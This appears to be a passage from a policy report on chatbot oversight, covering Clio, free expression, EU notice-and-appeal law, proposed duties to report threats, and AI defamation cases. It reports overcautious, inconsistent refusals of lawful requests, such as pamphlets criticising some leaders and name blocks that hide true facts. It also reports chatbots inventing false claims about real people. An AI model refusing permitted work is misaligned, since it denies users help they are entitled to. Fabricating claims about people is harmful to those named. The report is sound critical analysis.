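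In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. It has also helped Anthropic find false positives from the company's classifiers, which had been flagging job seekers who asked for advice on their own CVs and players who discussed combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

Clio protects users from curious employees better than from anyone else. It offers no mathematical guarantee that a description reveals nothing about an individual. Anthropic also still holds the original conversations, which a court can order it to hand over and a hacker might steal. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. This tracing is necessary for finding networks of fake accounts, but it leaves the users concerned with much the same privacy as under ordinary monitoring.

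### Free expression and private companies

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains governments, not private companies. Anthropic may refuse to help with codebreaking for any reason, but a law banning discussion of it would face a serious challenge in court. It is harder to separate a company's choice from government restriction when officials press the company to restrict something, as the National Security Agency reportedly did before Anthropic's block. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may try to persuade private firms but may not coerce them into punishing speech. Users can rarely tell whether officials persuaded or coerced a company, because their conversations are usually secret.

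Courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, its users have an interest in receiving information, and a government ban would affect them.

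Companies should respect free expression under international human rights standards, but the standards don't bind them as they bind states. The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, used these standards to assess the policies of six chatbots in 2024. It found their rules on hate speech and misinformation too vague, and the chatbots refused more than 40% of its 140 prompts. All six refused to write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's sport, while most would write one in favour. The group chose controversial prompts, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

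Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here's why that matters* describes a later test by the same group, which put 268 prompts to popular models and again found inconsistent standards. The group campaigns for free speech and may be quicker than others to call a refusal unjustified. Its finding of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because a company can more easily defend refusing all political posts, or none, than refusing only one side's.

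A study by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found inconsistency between countries in how AI chatbots respond. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Thailand punishes insults to its king with prison, so this caution might protect a user in Bangkok, but a Thai exile in Paris gains no protection from it and loses help with lawful criticism.

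Input restriction and live monitoring affect expression most because they can stop an answer. Automatic fact-checking can too if it withholds disputed claims, but if it only labels them, readers are free to disagree. Flags restrict nothing until the company acts on them, and the risk then is that it responds mainly to whichever political group complains most.

### Notice and appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people the right to know why an online service has acted against them, and often to appeal. The Act distinguishes hosting services, which store information at a user's request, from online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking its rules must tell the user why, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how to seek redress.

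Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and software alone may not decide them. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision isn't binding. Small firms are largely exempt from both articles.

Chatbots don't fit these categories well. A private conversation doesn't reach the public, and a refusal to answer doesn't remove anything the user posted. The law probably treats three common actions as follows, though courts may read it differently.

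| Action | Reasons under Article 17 | Complaint under Article 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot refuses or rewrites an answer | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| A company closes an account because of stored chats | Arguably required | Probably not required |
| A social network removes a chatbot's answer that a user posted there | Required | Required |

A user therefore has stronger rights when a social network deletes a post than when a chatbot company closes an account holding years of work. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but only as company policy.

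In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, above the 45 million at which the Act's strictest rules can apply. If the European Commission classified it as a very large search engine, OpenAI would have to assess and reduce risks to users' rights and submit to audits. Those duties alone would not let a user challenge a refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR limits the use of software alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Someone subject to such a decision can usually ask for a human to reconsider it. Automatically closing an account that someone needs for work might count as a significant effect, but blocking one answer is unlikely to.

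People who flag an answer also hear little back. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell people who report illegal content what it decided, but a false answer about fat and cancer usually isn't illegal. Christakis suggests notifying users, where feasible, when a company escalates their conversation to a reviewer. In the YouGov survey, 79% of Americans wanted platforms to notify users when a government agency requests their data.

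### Proposals for a legal duty to report threats

Several proposals made after Tumbler Ridge would stop companies from choosing whether to report. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, British Columbia's premier said it was unacceptable for companies to make that decision on their own. El Shennawy wrote in April 2026 that Canada's government might include a duty to report suspected imminent violence in a planned law on online harms.

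Van Dort proposes copying American child-protection law. Under that law, a provider that learns of child exploitation material must report it to a national clearing house, which passes the report to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. In Van Dort's version, companies would send serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police.

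There is a good case for this. Companies have commercial reasons to avoid upsetting customers, and they can't check whether someone owns a gun. A tipline could apply the same standard to every company and combine reports about one person from several chatbots. It could also adjust its threshold based on what the police found.

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which Van Dort cites as a precedent, requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Van Dort describes this as a duty for large platforms, but it applies to hosting services of any size. It is again uncertain whether a private chat counts as hosted information.

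The main objection is that a duty to report encourages companies to report too many people. Suppose the law fined a company $850,000 for each attacker it failed to report, and an unnecessary report cost the company $50 in staff time. By the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, the company would save money by reporting anyone with more than about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being an attacker. This calculation leaves out the harm a police visit does to an innocent person.

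The economist Előd Takáts showed with a mathematical model that high fines for missing money laundering can lead banks to report so many transactions that the reports lose their value. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. Chatbot companies may also lack the staff to screen reports properly. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

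Experts at a tipline would screen out some of these false alarms before they reached the police, but the experts would still read the innocent users' conversations. Futurism also warns that someone could pose as another person and type threats into ChatGPT to get armed police sent to that person's home. A company that must report quickly has less time to notice the impersonation.

A duty could also lead companies to monitor less to lower their legal risk, because Van Dort's model applies only to what a company knows and doesn't require it to search. Requiring searches would create a different problem in the United States, where courts might treat the company as a government agent and apply the constitutional limits on searches.

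In 1976 California's Supreme Court held in the *Tarasoff* case that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn of such threats increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in them. An increase that large seems implausible, given how few killers are in treatment, but people could similarly stop confiding in chatbots that were required to report threats.

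No workable duty would cover all planning. The Star describes a man who asked ChatGPT about supplies for a bomb, which he later set off in Las Vegas, and about which phones can be activated without personal details. The second question is legal and common among people who value their privacy, so a law that covered that question by itself would also cover many of them.

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* sets out a narrower framework. Companies would have to publish a policy on violent threats and follow it. A person would review each case, and companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. They would keep discretion over worrying conversations that aren't clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Companies would have no general duty to monitor.

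This is the most promising of the proposals, because a regulator could punish a company for ignoring its own procedure without punishing it for failing to predict an attack. That would weaken the incentive to report everyone. But it might not have changed the outcome in June 2025, when OpenAI applied a similar test and concluded that the threat wasn't imminent.

### False statements about people

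A false answer can harm someone who has never used the chatbot. Henderson and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT generated a false claim that a court had held their co-author Mark Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest the model associated Lemley with trade secrets because he writes about them.

American law makes it hard to win damages for such errors. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what others post, and Henderson and colleagues argue that whether it applies to AI depends on how the system works. A company has a stronger claim to protection if its chatbot only quotes web pages than if it composes new sentences. Even without that protection, the company can win if it wasn't careless or if readers had reason to doubt the answer.

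The radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI on these grounds in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because its warnings would have alerted a reasonable reader to possible errors, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and Walters had shown neither fault nor damage. The reasoning about warnings gives companies an easy defence, but the earlier experiments suggest that a general notice may do little to help readers tell true answers from false ones.

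Other claimants have done better than Walters, though without a final judgment. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August 2025. In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google over other false statements. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI summary that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says it lost customers as a result, a kind of damage that Walters couldn't show. Its case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

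In September 2025 a court in Hamburg took a stricter view of false claims by AI, issuing a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok wrote on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. An injunction stops a company from repeating a statement but doesn't compensate anyone for damage already done.

Europeans can also complain to a privacy regulator without proving damage. The campaign group noyb has filed two complaints about ChatGPT under the GDPR's accuracy principle. The first, in 2024, was about a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The second, in 2025, was about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT falsely said had murdered two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number of children. Later versions of ChatGPT searched the web and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argues that the false information may remain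 inside the model. Neither complaint had led to a published ruling against OpenAI by the end of 2025.

According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date of birth and could only block answers, which would also have hidden other information about the person. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. The block stopped ChatGPT from making that claim, but it also stopped it from telling people that Hood had exposed a bribery scandal, and it affected anyone else with the same name.

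Flags matter in US defamation law because a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company that lets its chatbot repeat a claim after receiving a detailed complaint about it is much more exposed to liability than one that never heard of the error. This gives companies a reason to act on such complaints quickly, but also to avoid making it too easy to complain.
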